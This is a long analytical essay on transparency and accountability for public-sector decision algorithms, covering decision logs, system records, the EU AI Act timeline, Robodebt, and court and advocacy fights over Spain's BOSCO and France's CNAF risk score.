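# Decision logs, stated objectives and lifetime monitoring for public-sector algorithms

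## What is being asked of public agencies

A public-sector algorithm is a computer procedure that makes or informs a public body's decisions about people. Some are formulas that officials wrote, such as a points table for a housing waiting list. Others are statistical models fitted to old case files. Agencies use them to choose which benefit claims to check, which child-protection reports to look at first and which buildings to inspect for fire risk. Often the algorithm only produces a number or a ranking, which an official then acts on.

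The idea of using algorithms in government is older than machine learning. Levy, Chasalow and Riley (2021), in *Algorithms and Decision-Making in the Public Sector*, trace it to mid-twentieth-century operations research and to the RAND Corporation. RAND was set up in 1948 as a think tank to do research for the US Air Force, and it later took its methods to city governments. In their account, the main change since then is that many more government functions depend on such tools. The tools appeal to local governments that are short of money. They mostly affect poor people, who deal with public agencies more than others do and often get no notice and no way to opt out. A flaw in a model also affects more cases than one caseworker's bad habit, because it affects every case that goes through the model.

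People disagree about which systems count. New York City set up a task force on "automated decision systems" in 2018, and its members could not agree on a definition in the first several months. One disagreement was over whether an Excel spreadsheet could qualify. There is a good case for including spreadsheets, because a simple formula can do as much damage as an elaborate model, as happened with Australia's Robodebt scheme.

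Anyone who wants to check a public agency's algorithm from outside needs the agency to provide a record of how each case was handled, a statement of what the algorithm is for, an explanation of the measurements used as proxies for that purpose, and evidence that the algorithm still works years after launch. Following one system from start to finish is the easiest way to see why.

### From a policy goal to a letter in the post

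A hypothetical agency pays housing benefit to 20,000 households, 10,000 in each of two districts. It overpays 5% of them, 500 in each district and 1,000 in all, though nobody at the agency knows this. Its staff can review 1,000 households a year, which would uncover about 50 overpayments if they picked households at random and all 1,000 if they picked perfectly. So the agency buys a model that gives every household a score from 0 to 100, and staff review the 1,000 households with the highest scores.

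The chain begins with a policy objective, which is the public goal stated in words. Suppose the minister's goal is to "get housing payments right". That could mean cutting waste or paying each household what the law entitles it to. The choice determines whether paying a household too little counts as a saving or an error.

Next, somebody turns the goal into an objective function, the quantity that the system is built to maximise or minimise. The agency could aim to find the most overpayments or to recover the most money, and these aims can put different households at the top of the list. Santa Clara County in California faced a similar choice with its Silicon Valley Triage Tool. The tool uses data from seven county agencies to predict which homeless people will cost public services the most in the coming year, so that the county can offer them permanent housing first. Its creators called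 it "a fair, objective tool for triage". Levy and colleagues think ranking people by cost may well be defensible, since people who cost more may also need more help, and the savings could pay for helping others. But it could give lower priority to young people who cost little now and will suffer more later, and to anyone whose costs are low for reasons unrelated to need. Levy and colleagues also cite work by Abebe and others on subsidies meant to keep a sudden loss of income from ruining a household, where slightly different but equally plausible ways of formalising the same goal could completely reverse the order of who should get help.

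The agency can't observe overpayment directly, so it needs a proxy, something it can measure instead. The obvious candidate is the overpayments that past reviewers recorded. The Family Screening Tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a model that forecasts the risk of child abuse and neglect, shows how much a proxy can differ from its target. Because maltreatment is hard to measure, the county used two proxies: whether it received another report about the child, and whether the child went into foster care. Reports depend on people in the community, who disproportionately reported Black and biracial families, and foster placement depends on the agency itself and the courts. The tool was therefore predicting, in large part, what people in the community and officials would do.

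The proxy then has to become a label, the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. For the housing agency, the label might be 1 where a reviewer recorded an overpayment and 0 where the reviewer found none. Someone, possibly an analyst at the vendor, has to decide before training starts whether a typing error by the agency's own staff counts as a 1, and whether a finding that the household later overturned on appeal does. They also have to decide how to handle households that nobody reviewed, which have no label.

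A score of 80 might mean an 80% chance of overpayment, or it might mean that the household ranks above 80% of the others, and a caseworker's screen shows the same number either way. If the score is a ranking, 4,000 households score above 80. The agency overpays only 1,000 households in total, so at most one in four of those 4,000 can be a true case. A caseworker who reads the ranking as a probability will be far too suspicious.

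The threshold is the score above which the agency acts. Here it depends on the staffing budget, because the agency reviews only the 1,000 households with the highest scores. If it hired enough people to review 2,000, the threshold would drop, and households whose circumstances had not changed would start to get letters. The agency also has to decide whether to use one threshold for everybody or to take 500 households from each district.

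An official then acts, with or without seeing the score. She may ask for bank statements, or suspend payment until they arrive. Written procedures are a poor guide to what she does, so *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) insists that agencies record what happened in use rather than rely on what the manual prescribes. The effect on the household depends on these details. A family that owes nothing may lose an afternoon to paperwork, or may miss the rent because the agency froze its benefit.

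A reviewer who read every line of the code would learn how the inputs turn into a score, but not why the agency preferred recovering money to making correct payments, who decided that overturned findings still count, or what staff do with a household that scores 97. Officials sometimes find this gap convenient. When Stanford's medical centre put senior administrators ahead of frontline workers for Covid vaccines, staff there blamed a "very complex algorithm". Levy and colleagues point out that the algorithm had correctly applied the rules that people at the centre chose.

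In the United States, the law often requires agencies that make policy to keep a record of their deliberations and evidence, which a court can later review, but it often exempts purchasing. If an agency treats a scoring model as a purchase, the choices described above can pass into a contract, and then to the vendor's developers, without anyone having to record the reasons. Levy and colleagues take this argument from Mulligan and Bamberger, who call this way of treating models the "procurement mindset". It seems appropriate for a cybersecurity tool but not for a model used to decide whose benefits to investigate.

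### One case and the whole system

Two kinds of record would fill the gap. The agency creates a decision log when it decides a case, recording the inputs, the version of the system, its output, what the official did and on what grounds. A system record is the set of documents about the system as a whole, covering its purpose, design choices, data, tests, later changes and the officials responsible.

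In the housing agency, a log entry might show that a household scored 97 in March under version 2 of the model, that the rent figure came from last year's claim, that the reviewer asked for bank statements, and that she found no overpayment and closed the case. The system record would show why the model was trained on past reviewers' findings, who approved that, how the model performed in tests in each district, and when version 2 replaced version 1. Cobbe and colleagues use the term "reviewability" to describe a process whose records let an outsider assess both individual decisions and the system as a whole.

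An agency that keeps only a decision log or only a system record will miss some kinds of error. If the rent figure for one household is out of date, the log will show it but the system record won't. Robodebt is an example of the opposite problem, an error that would show up in the system record but not in the log.

Robodebt, an Australian government scheme for recovering welfare overpayments, relied on income averaging. Instead of using a record of what a person earned each fortnight, this method takes the person's income over a long period, such as a tax year, and spreads it evenly across the fortnights. In a hypothetical case, a worker earns 13,000 dollars in the first half of a year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the second half while earning nothing. Spread over 26 fortnights, the income comes to 500 dollars a fortnight. The calculation therefore treats the worker as having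 earned 500 dollars in every fortnight of unemployment, and produces a debt that the worker does not owe.

A Royal Commission reported on the scheme in 2023. It found that the heavy reliance on automated income averaging did not comply with the Social Security Act, according to *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems*, an article in the Australian trade publication IDM. The commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automation in government services, with clear routes to review and plain-language explanations on departments' websites.

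A perfect decision log would not have been enough to expose this fault, because every entry could have shown the same division, done correctly. Someone had to examine the rule itself and whether the statute allowed it, which calls for a system record that states the legal basis and names an official beside it. The log would still have mattered to each person with a debt notice, who needed to see that the 500 dollars was an average before they could dispute it.

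### Who the records are for

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article about European governance, Bovens distinguishes accountability from transparency, though people often use the two words interchangeably. The article defines accountability narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which is whoever receives the account, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

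Under this definition, an agency doesn't account to anyone just by publishing a description of its model on a website. The description may give a forum what it needs, but nobody has to read it, and nobody can make the agency answer questions about it. Consulting the public before launch isn't accountability either, because an account is given after the conduct it covers. Bovens leaves room for soft consequences. He writes of "consequences" rather than "sanctions", the word others use, because many ombudsmen get people redress without being able to impose penalties.

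The forums want different things. The person affected wants to know why the agency picked her case, what it believed about her and how to contest it, so she needs her own log entry in words she can follow. A court asks whether the agency acted lawfully. In English administrative law, as Cobbe and colleagues explain, this mostly means examining the process rather than whether the outcome was right. The court checks whether the decision-maker considered everything relevant, left out what was irrelevant and got the facts straight, and it may need both the log and the system record to do so. Auditors look for patterns, so they need thousands of log entries together with the test results. Legislators will want to know whether the system pursues the goal they voted for. The wider public, including journalists and campaign groups, needs to know that the system exists before it can ask about it.

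Bovens sorts forums into political, legal, administrative, professional and social ones. Each judges the same conduct by its own criteria, which he calls the problem of many eyes. He also observes that social forums (interest groups, clients, citizens) often lack any power to judge or sanction. The people with the most at stake in a benefits algorithm belong to this weakest kind of forum, so a claimant's copy of her log entry is much more useful to her if a tribunal or an ombudsman can act on it.

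The opposite difficulty is the problem of many hands. So many people contribute to what a large organisation does that an outsider can't tell who is answerable, and Bovens describes the result as a mix of "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". A forum can hold the whole organisation to account, or its head, or any member, or each person for their own part. Bovens thinks the last option is morally the most adequate. It also depends most on records. The people involved in an algorithm include the minister, the manager who wrote the tender, the vendor's analyst and the caseworker. Unless somebody wrote down at the time who chose the label and who set the threshold, a forum is unlikely to work it out afterwards.

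### "High-risk" in European law

The European Union's AI Act makes part of this a legal duty. It classifies AI systems by the harm they could do, and Articles 8 to 27 set out its heaviest requirements for design, compliance and monitoring, which apply to "high-risk" systems. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* describes two ways a system can qualify as high-risk. Annex I covers AI safety components in products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including biometrics, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. Most of the systems that worry critics of public agencies would fall under Annex III, and a benefit-scoring model fits best under essential services.

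A system may stay in the category even if a person signs off its decisions. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026), a law-firm note about employment, reports that the European Commission's draft guidance considers how much the system actually influences the decision, so a human's formal final approval does not necessarily change the classification. The same reasoning would apply to the housing agency, whose reviewers make every final decision but see only the households the model selects. It is more doubtful whether the Act would cover a simple averaging formula like Robodebt's, even though the EU's own list of AI technologies includes expert systems as well as machine learning.

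These duties were due to start in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national supervisory authorities were not ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to Annex I systems. Legal 500's note *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (20 November 2026) gives the same dates and stresses that they will not move automatically if the standards are late again.

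For public agencies a third date, 2 August 2030, may matter more. High-risk systems already in service when the duties begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but the amended Act requires providers and users of systems intended for public authorities to comply by that date regardless. If the invented housing agency were in an EU country, switched on its model in November 2027 and made no significant design changes, it could run the model for more than two and a half years before the high-risk duties applied.

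## The case for recording how decisions are made

Suppose the housing agency's model is a random forest, a common kind of machine-learning model. It consists of hundreds or thousands of decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about a household, and it combines the trees' results into one score. A single tree is easy to follow, but Coglianese and Lehr (2019) point out in *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance* that an analyst who has read one tree knows nothing about how the forest as a whole makes its predictions. If a household asks why it scored 97, the agency may have no explanation short enough to put in a letter.

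Supporters of procedural transparency think outsiders can review the decision from records of what people chose, who chose it and why. Somebody decided to train the model on past reviewers' findings, somebody signed off the tests, and a caseworker suspended a payment. Outsiders can judge these choices without understanding how the random forest works.

The best argument for this view is that courts already treat officials this way. Nobody can observe an official's reasoning directly either. English administrative law has no general duty to give reasons, as Cobbe and colleagues note, and American courts ordinarily refuse to probe an official's mental processes. Judges examine the process the official followed, and some of their rules carry over to models fairly easily. If an analyst included nationality as an input, a judge can see that in the list of inputs and ask for a justification without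 knowing how much weight the model gave it.

The rule against irrelevant considerations is harder to apply to characteristics the model infers. It may be able to infer nationality from surname, postcode and family size together, even if nationality isn't one of its inputs. To detect this, a reviewer needs the scores broken down by nationality, so the agency has to keep the scores and know each person's nationality.

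### Why explaining the model isn't enough

Much research aims to explain machine-learning models' outputs in terms people can follow. Cobbe and colleagues accept that this helps with some tasks, such as engineering a better model, but they argue that the fault often lies in the system's purpose, in a bad assumption behind its design or in how staff use it. Robodebt's averaging formula was easy to explain, yet it still produced debts that people didn't owe.

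They also think explanations put the work on the wrong person. A claimant who receives an account of the model has to understand it, find the flaw and argue her case, usually about a system she had no real choice about accepting. Most people care more about what the process is for and what it does to them than about how the model works.

They also worry about what they call unwitting opacity. The people who run a system may not record the organisational side of it because they don't realise that anyone will need it. For example, nobody takes minutes at the meeting where a manager sets the threshold. An agency that equates transparency with explaining its model is unlikely to notice that such records are missing.

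### Twelve steps to document

Cobbe and colleagues divide a system's life into four stages (commissioning, model building, decision-making and investigation) and twelve steps, and ask what a reviewer would need from each.

Commissioning covers everything that brings the system into existence, and managers are usually accountable for it. The records should show what the system will do, why the agency needs it and which process it replaces. They can include board minutes and consultants' reports. If the agency carried out an impact assessment, it should record who did the assessment, what risks they found and what the agency changed as a result. For anything it buys, the agency needs the tender, the contract, the specification and the acceptance tests, along with a right to audit the supplier or compel it to hand over information. An applicant in Australia could not find out how an automated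 system calculated rental subsidies because the third party that supplied the system claimed intellectual property in it.

Model building includes data collection, data preparation, training and testing. At this stage, the agency should record where the data came from, which alternatives the developers rejected, how they filled in missing values, and which proxies they chose and why. Datasheets, which describe datasets, and model cards, which describe a trained model's intended use and performance, are existing standard forms for some of this information. The training records should also list the settings developers used and the methods they tried and dropped, in enough detail for someone else to reconstruct the model at least partly.

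The choice of test matters as much as the result. Critics said an American model for predicting reoffending was racially biased because, of the defendants who committed no further crimes, it gave medium or high risk ratings to black people at over double the rate for white people. Its developers replied that it was fair because black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate. In practice a model can't meet both definitions of fairness, so somebody has to choose between them. Cobbe and colleagues want that choice recorded so that others can dispute it.

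At the decision-making stage, the records cover deployment, use and consequences. Deployment records cover the manuals, staff training and technical set-up. Use is recorded in the decision log, which should also show what staff saw on the screen. Records of consequences include how the agency told the household about the decision, and any process the decision set off. For example, if suspending a housing payment automatically prompts a check by the tax office, the agency should record that as well.

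Investigation records cover audits and disclosures. For each audit, the agency notes who carried it out, why and how, what they found and how the agency responded. For each disclosure, it notes what it released, to whom, in what form and on what legal basis. These records let a parliament check whether the agency fixed a fault that an auditor reported two years earlier.

An agency need not record everything. Cobbe and colleagues say the information it keeps and provides should be relevant to the people likely to call for an account, accurate (which includes being complete and representative), proportionate to the scrutiny needed, and comprehensible to those who will read it. Indiscriminate logging takes up huge amounts of storage and makes the useful records hard to find. It also creates a privacy risk, since a detailed file on 20,000 households' finances could leak, or the police could seek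 access to it.

The agency decides what is proportionate to record, usually before anybody has complained, so it can leave out what a later reviewer needs. The framework doesn't settle this problem. It leaves the details to the people responsible for each system, and its creators say that putting it into practice still needs research.

### Fishbowls and reasons

Coglianese and Lehr distinguish two kinds of government transparency. Fishbowl transparency lets the public see what officials are doing, through open meetings, published documents and freedom-of-information requests. Reasoned transparency requires the government to explain why it acted, by applying its stated principles to the evidence and showing why it rejected the alternatives. If the housing agency published its vendor contract and source code, that would be fishbowl transparency. Reasoned transparency would require it to explain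 why it ranks households by the chance of an overpayment rather than the amount.

Giving reasons requires disclosing some facts, so the two kinds of transparency overlap. But Coglianese and Lehr argue that inscrutable models raise a distinctive problem only for reasoned transparency, and that the problem is smaller than it looks. An inspector who penalises a business for storing food too warm generally has to show that her thermometer is accurate and that she used it properly, but she isn't asked to explain how it works. They think an agency can defend a model in the same way.

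How much an agency has to disclose depends on its legal duty. American constitutional law requires government action to have at least a rational link to a legitimate purpose. An agency could arguably meet that test by disclosing the outcome its model predicts and the objective function the model optimises. When a decision deprives an individual of something the Constitution protects, the agency must go further. It should give her the data it holds about her so that she can correct any errors. It should disclose how often the model is wrong on test data, which the developers kept out of training. It should also provide the results of checks, some of them cryptographic, that the software ran as intended.

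When an agency uses a model to help make general rules, it must also justify its choice of outcome and objective, including the trade-offs between competing aims. It must answer serious public comments and show that the model achieves what the agency claims.

Little of this requires the source code, so trade secrets are less of an obstacle than they seem. The objective function expresses the government's own goal, so a vendor would struggle to claim it as a secret. If the vendor has added confidential terms to the function, the agency can remove them before publishing the rest, and a judge can review anything sensitive in private.

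The article doesn't treat the error rate carefully enough. Suppose that 400 of the 1,000 households the model selects turn out to have an overpayment. The model has wrongly flagged 600 households and missed another 600 overpayments, so it is right about 18,800 of 20,000 households, or 94%. A model that flagged nobody would be right about 95% of them but would find no overpayments, whereas this one finds eight times as many as picking 1,000 households at random would. An agency should therefore publish both how many households its model wrongly flags and how many overpayments it misses, because a claimant can learn very little from a single accuracy figure.

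Coglianese and Lehr mainly ask what US federal law requires, which is too little to be a good guide to what a reviewer needs. They cite a count of 64 cases since 1982 in which the Supreme Court reviewed whether an agency's action was "arbitrary and capricious", the usual standard. The agency won more than 90% of them. More importantly for welfare systems, agencies generally don't have to explain whom they choose to investigate. If a US federal agency used the housing model only to pick households for review, it might not have to explain the model to them at all.

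Another limit of reasoned transparency is that it requires a sound justification, which may differ from how the decision was actually made. An agency could write a thoughtful defence of a threshold that it chose because it could afford only so many reviewers. Anyone checking the decision would need records made at the time to notice the difference, which is a good reason to supplement the official reasons with the kind of documentation that Cobbe and colleagues describe.

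### Whether the records exist

Everything so far depends on complete records, and there is some evidence that outsiders can't get them. In *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City*, Brauneis and Goodman tested the limits of transparency in government by filing open-records requests with state and local governments. They found "a big gap" between how much government algorithms matter and how much of them the public can see. They consider secrecy a particular problem in government because public decisions can be especially weighty and elected governments have special duties of accountability.

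*Transparency's AI Problem*, an essay on the Knight First Amendment Institute's website, notes that governments often buy their AI tools from private companies, which makes it even harder for the public to find out what the government is doing. According to Coglianese and Lehr, Brauneis and Goodman mainly recommend changing the contracts. An agency can specify from the start what the vendor may keep confidential, or have the vendor waive trade-secret protection altogether.

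That would help with documents the vendor already has, but if nobody took minutes of a meeting, neither it nor a freedom-of-information request would produce them. The agency has to create such records while it is building the system.

Partial records can even make things worse because, as Cobbe and colleagues warn, they may lead reviewers to look in the wrong place. If the housing agency logs everything its caseworkers do but has no record of how the vendor's analyst defined an overpayment, an auditor who finds too many false alarms will probably blame the caseworkers.

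### A dossier for each system

A recent proposal would make this sort of documentation part of American administrative law. When a court reviews an agency's action, it relies on the administrative record, which is the evidence and reasons the agency had at the time. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes adding to this record a "Model and System Dossier" for every AI system the agency used in the action. The dossier would document the system's purpose, how the agency evaluated and monitors it, and which versions the agency has used.

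The version history matters because of a companion rule, the "material-model-change trigger", which would specify when updating a system amounts to amending the rule it applies. The agency would have to go through a legal process before making such an update. The housing agency presumably wouldn't need that process for its vendor to fix a display error. It would be hard to justify skipping it, though, if version 2 started counting findings that households had overturned on appeal, because that would in effect change whom the agency suspects.

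Caputo would also change the grounds on which courts defer to agencies. Coglianese and Lehr expect judges to defer on technical questions because agencies have the expertise. Under Caputo's "deference to audit", judges would instead defer after checking that the agency had audited its AI against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy. This gives agencies a reason to carry out audits, which a duty to keep files does not. It also makes the quality of the standards important, because an agency that passed a weak audit would be harder to challenge than it is now.

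Caputo expects the dossier system to reduce the overall burden of paperwork, because an agency can often reuse one evaluation across many decisions. He takes seriously the objection that it would add paperwork, and argues that a century of procedural requirements has itself made government hard to understand. His example is the EPA's recent revision of its limit on fine-particle pollution, which took three years to change one number and involved 700,000 public comments and a 200-page preamble.

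The arithmetic supports him for large systems. If a dossier takes 500 hours of staff time, an agency with 1,000 cases a year spends half an hour per case, and one with 10,000 spends three minutes. But a system that helps decide 40 child removals a year would need twelve and a half hours per case, and those may be the cases where documentation matters most. It would make more sense to scale the requirements to the harm a system can do than to the number of cases it handles. US agencies already sort their systems roughly this way. They designated 445 of the 3,611 AI uses in the 2025 federal inventory as high-impact.

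Somebody also has to read the dossiers. A court reads them when someone sues, and few people sue over an afternoon spent on paperwork. Caputo hopes that AI will make the reading easier by letting courts, Congress and the public question large records and find the assumptions behind an agency's conclusions. He thinks existing tools could support a basic version of this, given testing, monitoring and legal safeguards. That is plausible for searching and summarising, but making the dossiers easier to read doesn't give anybody a reason to read them. The tools would also need auditing, because an overseer who relies on a summary won't know if it has left out an important assumption.

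Finally, this view assumes that agencies can put their objectives and proxies into words. This is easier with algorithms than with caseworkers, because developers can't train a model without giving it something to optimise. A written objective function therefore always exists somewhere, whereas a caseworker may never have spelled out her priorities, even to herself. The function doesn't include the reasoning behind it, however. "Find as many recorded overpayments as possible" is precise, but it doesn't show how many innocent families the minister was willing to inconvenience for each overpayment found.

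The minister may prefer not to state a precise objective. Vague goals like "get housing payments right" are politically useful because people who disagree about what they mean can all support them. Requiring a written objective might force those people to settle their disagreement, but it might also just produce a sentence vague enough for everyone to sign. A reviewer could then read a complete set of records and still be unable to tell whether the model was doing what the policy intended.

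## Four rival views of what agencies owe the public

Procedural records show outsiders what people chose, but not the model itself. Campaigners in Spain and France think the public should get the model as well. Others would show it only to inspectors, because a published scoring rule is easier to cheat. Some academics doubt that certain systems should exist, however good their records are. The US government and the European Commission worry that heavy requirements will keep useful tools from the public.

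### Publish the system itself

Spain subsidises electricity for people who struggle to pay their bills, and a government program called BOSCO decides who qualifies. Civio, a Spanish foundation that campaigns for open government, built a web tool for checking eligibility. Some users reported that BOSCO had turned them down even though Civio's tool had found them eligible. According to Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions*, the foundation showed in 2019 that significant errors in BOSCO were keeping eligible people from getting the subsidy.

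Civio wanted the source code to look for more errors, and the government refused. The courts sided with the government in 2022 and again in 2024. According to Civio's *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code* (2024), the judges in the 2024 ruling accepted an official report claiming that someone who knew the code could attack BOSCO's systems, mine cryptocurrency and even access the tax agency's data.

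In September 2025 the Supreme Court ordered the government to release the code. Civio's *This is the landmark ruling that sets a new standard* (2025) summarises the judgment as requiring transparency for any public algorithm that affects people's rights, and as rejecting national security and intellectual property as automatic grounds for secrecy. An agency could presumably still justify secrecy by proving a specific danger. Bonnet Parejo (2025) reads the judgment as recognising a right of access to a public algorithm's source code, but people may still have to challenge agencies to get it. Vink (2026) reports in *Hidden automated decisions for social services* that Civio is preparing new requests to challenge administrations that refuse to comply, and that its priorities include algorithms in social security and public employment services.

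BOSCO is an easy case for publication. It checks whether applicants meet conditions already published in law, so publishing the code reveals no secret about who qualifies. Any difference between the code and the law is a mistake that should be fixed.

Computer security specialists have long answered the government's worry about attackers by arguing that a system's safety shouldn't depend on secrecy. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, trace this view to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military communication system should cause no trouble if the enemy stole it. Secrecy hides flaws from researchers who would report them, while attackers may find them anyway, and designers who rely on secrecy can feel safer than they are. Hall and colleagues accept that a well-built system may be harder to attack if outsiders don't know how it works. They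 also cite a warning from the security writer Schneier that open code improves security only if people actually study it and developers fix the bugs promptly.

The analogy works less well for systems that choose whom to investigate. An army can let the enemy learn its cipher because it keeps the key secret. A risk score has no key, so someone who knows the variables and weights can work out their own score. The closest substitute for a key is random selection, because if an agency also checks some households at random, nobody can be sure of avoiding investigation.

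France has published a risk score of this kind, including its weights. CNAF, the national family-benefits fund, heads a network of local offices that pay 13.8 million households a month. It scores every household monthly for the risk of an overpayment. La Quadrature du Net, a digital-rights association, asked for the code, and CNAF refused, saying publication would compromise the fight against fraud. Bastien Le Querrec, the association's legal specialist, describes the outcome in Viva Magazine's *La Quadrature du Net dénonce l'algorithme de la CNAF*. In December 2022, the commission that advises on access to official documents backed the refusal for the current version but not for older ones. CNAF handed over two old versions in 2023 but blacked out some criteria that it still used. The association ran simulations and reported that scores rose as a household accumulated signs of poverty.

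CNAF changed its approach in January 2026, when it put a new version of the algorithm into use. In its press kit, *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l'algorithme d'appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026), it announced that anyone could now look up the variables, their weights and how the program combines them.

CNAF's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026) explains that the score estimates the chance that a household's file contains an overpayment of at least €600 that has run for at least six months. It uses logistic regression, a statistical method in which each characteristic multiplies the odds by a fixed number. For a household that receives a €300 monthly top-up for low earners and has a 20-year-old living at home, the model for recent months multiplies the odds by 2.6 for the top-up, 2.1 for the adult child and 1.8 for total benefits of between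 €200 and €1,400 a month, which together make the odds nearly ten times higher. If an otherwise identical household without these features had a 5% chance of such an overpayment, this one would have a chance of about 34%.

Nobody outside France Travail, the public employment service, can do the same calculation for the model it is testing to choose which jobseekers to check. La Quadrature du Net explains in *France Travail déploie un outil de profilage algorithmique* (2026) that it has the list of 26 variables but not the rules that combine them, so it can't simulate which groups the model targets.

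In October 2024, La Quadrature du Net and 14 other organisations asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to end CNAF's use of its score. Ten more joined them in January 2026. Their brief of that month, *Mémoire en observations* (2026), uses the newly published weights as evidence. The claimants accept that CNAF can consider a family's situation when calculating a benefit, but argue that raising the family's chance of an inspection because of that situation treats it less favourably and is discrimination. CNAF replies that it can't avoid variables that reflect income, because many benefits depend on income. It says it kept a sensitive variable only where the benefit rules explained the link with overpayments, and that it left out sex, address and nationality.

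The code can't show whether leaving out nationality worked. A study by CNAF's own statisticians provides better evidence. According to the La Quadrature du Net brief, the study found that households with a non-EU national make up a larger share of the top 5% of scores than of all recipients. The code also doesn't show what staff do with the scores. According to CNAF ethics committee minutes quoted in the brief, staff check nearly every file in the top 1%.

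How important the score appears depends on which figure an agency publicises. CNAF stresses that the score leads to fewer than 1% of its 31.5 million checks a year, but 92% of those 31.5 million are automatic corrections from data exchanges with other bodies. According to CNAF's own note, the score leads to 46% of the checks that inspectors carry out in person.

Clubic's *Oui, la CAF a ouvert son algorithme, mais la transparence s'arrête là* reports that La Quadrature du Net also complains that CNAF has not released the training data. CNAF could hardly publish the 12,000 household files in that data, but it could publish far more statistics about them.

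At the end of January 2026, CNAF still hadn't released the version of the algorithm in use when the claimants first went to court. Génération-NT's *L'algorithme de la CAF est désormais dans le viseur de 25 organisations* reported that the claimants expected a public hearing that spring and hoped for a referral to the EU's Court of Justice. The Défenseur des droits, France's rights ombudsman, supported them in an opinion for the court, writing that a presumption of indirect discrimination "seems established".

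### Show it to inspectors only

CNAF originally justified secrecy by saying that publication would help people cheat. Eli Talbert, a data scientist at US Special Operations Command, generalizes this argument in *When Algorithmic Transparency Backfires* (The Regulatory Review, 2026). He distinguishes "audit transparency", which gives regulators access to a system's design, training data and outcomes, from "operational transparency", which gives the decision criteria to the people and companies that the system evaluates.

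People can game a system when what it measures differs from what its owner cares about. Once they know the rule, they no longer have to guess which inputs matter, and they can change those inputs without improving what the owner cares about. Talbert cites the industry that raises people's credit scores without making them more creditworthy, and websites that adapt their text to search rankings without becoming more informative.

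Talbert would prefer audit transparency when three conditions all hold: people have a strong incentive to beat the system, they have the technical ability to work out how inputs affect decisions, and the measure differs from the outcome it stands for. BOSCO doesn't seem to meet the last condition, since anyone who satisfies its legal criteria is entitled to the subsidy.

CNAF's score is a harder case. Claimants of some benefits now receive income declarations pre-filled by CNAF, and they can correct the figures. If a household makes at least two downward corrections that specialist staff haven't verified, and these average more than €150 a month, its odds almost triple. Someone who plans to hide income and has read CNAF's note would know to keep the average below €150. Most of the other inputs are much harder to manipulate. Few parents would send a 20-year-old away to reduce their chance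 of an inspection, and few claimants would give up €300 a month to avoid suspicion. Talbert's conditions leave out how hard or costly it is to change an input, which matters a great deal for welfare systems. An agency could hide the few thresholds that are easy to evade and publish the rest.

Inspectors can also see things that the public shouldn't. CNAF audits 6,000 randomly chosen households a year, and it trained the new model on two years of these audits. France's national audit office examines whether the sample is representative and whether CNAF followed the audit procedure. Journalists couldn't do this without reading private files. Talbert's example is the US Census Bureau's research data centres, where approved researchers use restricted data in secure rooms. A similar arrangement could let auditors and academics see a model's full details without making those details public.

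Talbert answers the worry that inspectors may do nothing by arguing that publication only shifts enforcement to people who aren't accountable for the results. Talbert would instead give auditors more power and individuals stronger rights to challenge decisions. This supports better inspection but is a weak reason for secrecy, since a regulator can still act on a model that the public has seen. Civio found errors in BOSCO because rejected applicants complained to it. An inspector who had the code but never heard from those applicants might not have known where to look.

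Talbert concedes that secrecy makes decisions harder to challenge, and says people should at least learn that an algorithm was involved, which general categories of information it used and how to seek redress. But a household that learns only that the agency considered "income and family situation" can't spot that its rent figure is a year old. It needs the actual values, which the agency can disclose without revealing the weights.

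The weakest part of Talbert's proposal is that agencies would report significant disparities between groups to regulators but not to the public. Clubic's *France Travail veut utiliser l'IA pour profiler des millions de demandeurs d'emploi*, citing figures that La Quadrature du Net took from CNAF, reports that people on the minimum-income benefit made up 13% of CNAF's recipients in 2024 and 51% of the checks that its score produced. Fear of gaming can justify hiding a threshold. But it's hard to see how publishing figures like these would help anyone hide income, so that fear can't justify hiding whom the agency checks.

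CNAF's ethics committee shows that inspectors and the public can overlap. CNAF gave the committee its study of which groups the score picks out. Some of the organisations suing CNAF have seats on the committee, and the study became evidence in court. To the claimants, this is how a good inspection body should work, but an agency that expects its studies to end up in court may share less.

### Ask first whether to automate

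Both of these positions concern who gets to look at a system the agency already runs. *Seeing Without Knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018) lists ten limits of transparency as a way of holding algorithms to account, and several apply to public agencies. Exposing a harm changes little if nobody with power responds. An organisation can release so much material that readers miss what matters. People may see inside a system without understanding it, and the version they study may already be out of date. If even those with full access can't explain a system's successes and failures, Ananny and Crawford suggest asking whether anyone should build it.

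In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan (2023) examine systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then base a decision about that person on the prediction. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, picked eight consequential systems and tested each against seven objections. The objections applied to every system, and redesign couldn't easily remove them.

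The hypothetical housing agency illustrates two of the objections. First, an accurate prediction doesn't show which action would help. If most overpayments happen because the claim form is confusing, improving the form will do more good than identifying suspect households more accurately. Second, predictions are difficult to contest, because a household that can prove it has paid its rent still can't prove that it differs from the families in the training data.

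Wang and colleagues conclude that developers should have to show that such a tool isn't harmful. Usually, critics have to prove harm after launch, often without access to the data. They chose the eight systems for their importance, so the result doesn't prove that every system of this type will fail. CNAF's score also falls partly outside their definition, because it estimates whether a file already contains an error, which an inspector can check. Predictions about whether a parent will harm a child are much less certain.

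Good records can make it harder to ask whether a system should exist. For its new score, CNAF set up an ethics committee, adopted a charter, carried out a data-protection impact assessment and tested for bias. CNAF then concludes in its note that scoring is justified, partly because its staff is limited. A critic who thinks the state shouldn't score poor families at all now has to argue against a careful, well-documented process.

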